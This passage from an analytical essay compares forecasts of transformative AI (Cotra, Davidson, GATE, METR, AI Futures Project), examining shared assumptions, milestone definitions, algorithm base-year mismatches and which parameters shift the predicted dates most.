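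This reverses if the forecast is for an economic event, such as a tenfold rise in output. If AI eventually learns every task, a σ of 0.2 rather than 0.61 delays that rise by about a year in the small model. But if AI never gets beyond 90% of tasks, output with the same buildings and machines can rise 45-fold with σ at 0.61 and only 6.5-fold with σ at 0.2. With the lower σ, output never rises tenfold unless the economy also adds a lot of ordinary capital. Two people who agree on everything about AI could therefore disagree about whether transformative AI ever arrives, because they assume different values of σ.

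Substitution also matters more when most of the progress has to come from software. If training compute stopped growing, for example because of a chip shortage, the last four orders of magnitude would take 8.4 years without AI's help, 5.8 years with σ at 0.2 and 4.2 years with σ at 0.61. The gap between the two values of σ would grow from eight months to 19. If compute kept growing but progress had to span eight orders of magnitude, the gap would be 16 months. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, most of the progress comes from software in the majority of simulations, so assumptions about research labour have more influence there than in the small model.

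Substitution matters most in the case Whitfill and Wu studied, where the number of chips is fixed and AI does all of the research. But that case arises mainly after AI can do every research task, so in most of the models substitution affects what happens after the forecast date more than the date itself.

### One requirement in three forecasts

The main forecasts from the biological and economic approaches aren't independent, because Davidson and GATE both base their training requirement on Cotra's. Davidson moved her distribution up by one order of magnitude, and GATE cites her for its central value and its range. Similar dates from the two approaches are therefore less reassuring than they would be if the forecasts were independent. If Cotra's weights for the anchors were wrong, all three forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

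GATE also took the idea of an effective FLOP gap, the returns to hardware research and the method for setting a ceiling on hardware efficiency from Davidson's report. Its planner and its costs for expanding the chip supply are new, but they mostly affect investment and growth. The AI Futures Project's model is more independent because it estimates the requirement from measured performance on coding tasks.

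GATE and Davidson both draw on Cotra, but GATE's figure of 10^36.5 is 1.5 orders of magnitude above the median that Davidson took. A higher figure is reasonable for AI that can do every task in the economy, but GATE doesn't explain the size of the increase. At the measured growth rate, the increase delays the date by about a year and a half.

GATE also leaves Cotra's figure in terms of 2020 algorithms while measuring training runs in 2025 terms. The size of the resulting error depends on how fast algorithms improved in between:

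| Algorithmic progress, 2020–2025 | 10^36.5 converted to 2025 terms | Effect on the date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year (Cotra and Davidson's assumption) | 10^35.9 | 0.6 years earlier |
| 1.7-fold a year (GATE's initial rate) | 10^35.3 | 1.1 years earlier |
| 3-fold a year (measured) | 10^34.1 | 2.3 years earlier |

A smaller mismatch partly offsets this. GATE starts from the training run for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, so the run's algorithms were about a year old by GATE's base date. With 2025 algorithms, perhaps a third of the stated compute would have achieved the same result. Correcting for this would make the predicted date about half a year later.

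Davidson's forecast has a similar ambiguity. He states his requirement of 10^36 FLOP in terms of 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI describes the same parameter on the model's website as an amount of "2022 FLOP". If algorithms improve threefold a year, the two readings differ by almost one order of magnitude, which moves the forecast by about a year. At the slower rate Davidson assumed, they differ by a quarter of an order of magnitude.

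These corrections are small compared with GATE's range of eight orders of magnitude, but larger than the effect of σ in the small model. Making them requires no new evidence, unlike settling the value of σ.

### What each forecast dates

Some of the disagreement between forecasts isn't about AI progress, because they date different events.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | A developer can afford to train AI that would raise world growth about tenfold | About 2050 |
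| Davidson (2023) | AI could do every cognitive task, with enough compute to replace the people doing them | 2043 |
| GATE (2025) | AI can do every task in the economy, including physical ones | 2034 |
| Crox's rerun of Davidson's model (2025) | AI could do every cognitive task | About 2030 |
| Kwa's model for METR (2026) | AI can do 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI matches the best human researchers' judgement and makes human AI researchers unnecessary | 2027 |

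Cotra's date is when the compute for the training run becomes affordable. The economic change that defines her milestone would come later, because a developer would still have to carry out the run and firms would have to use the result. Davidson's date requires enough chips to replace everyone who does cognitive work, but no firm has to adopt the AI. GATE's date requires no particular number of digital workers. Its list of tasks is the most demanding of the three, although the model makes physical tasks unrealistically easy by leaving out the need for robots.

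The last two rows concern a single industry, so forecasting a superhuman researcher in 2027 is compatible with forecasting full automation of cognitive work in the 2030s. The gap between the two dates partly reflects an assumption about how quickly research skill carries over to other fields.

The rows are harder to compare because the events don't always come in the same order. In GATE, growth becomes explosive before full automation. Davidson expected adoption to take several years longer than the improvement in capabilities, so he expected the economy to change most after AI can already do everything. Converting a date for one milestone into a date for another requires an assumption about adoption, and neither the anchors method nor GATE includes one.

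The choice of milestone can matter as much as the disputed parameters. In the small model, AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives almost four years before AI that can do all of them, even without feedback. By comparison, the extra order of magnitude that Davidson added to Cotra's requirement delays arrival by about a year.

### Ranking the assumptions

The small model allows a rough ranking across both approaches. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others at their central values, with a requirement of 10^36.5 and compute and software growing at the measured rates:

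| Assumption | Change | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year | 8.9 years |
| Training requirement | 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP | 7.8 years |
| Algorithmic progress | 3-fold to 16-fold a year | 4.3 years |
| Milestone | 20% of tasks to all tasks | 3.9 years |
| Effective FLOP gap, with AI's help and σ at 0.61 | 1 to 8 OOMs | 2.4 years |
| Base year for the requirement | 2025 to 2020, at measured progress | 2.3 years |
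| Growth in physical compute | 3.6-fold to 2.5-fold a year | 1.9 years |
| AI's help with research | None to the limit with σ at 0.61 | 1.4 years |
| Largest run at the start of 2025 | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 year |
| σ between research tasks | 0.2 to 0.61 | 0.6 years |

The ranges aren't equally plausible, so the order shouldn't be taken too literally. The top row compares an old assumption with a measurement, and few forecasters would now defend 3.6-fold growth for the past six years. It is still uncertain whether the measured rate will last. If growth in physical compute slowed to the recent growth rate of chip sales, transformative AI would arrive about two years later. There has been less direct evidence to narrow the range for the requirement, so a forecaster who still relies on the anchors can choose from nearly all of it.

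A wider FLOP gap brings the date forward, as it did in Davidson's model. The FLOP requirement affects the speed of takeoff as well as the date. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at 25% with his median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, and said he would raise it to 40% if the median were 10^31.

The requirement and the gap are also among the assumptions that move the date most in Davidson's sensitivity test and in Epoch AI's experience with GATE. The small model mainly understates how much the difficulty of new discoveries matters, which is one of the two parameters that affect Kwa's date most. It matters more in his model because AI does much more of the research there.

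GATE is not well suited to testing the strongest bottlenecks. When ρ is far below zero, the search for the best plan can become numerically unstable, and Epoch AI advises users to keep ρ above −5, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. This limit probably matters little for a date based on what AI can do, but it excludes some of the cases that would most challenge the model's conclusions about growth.
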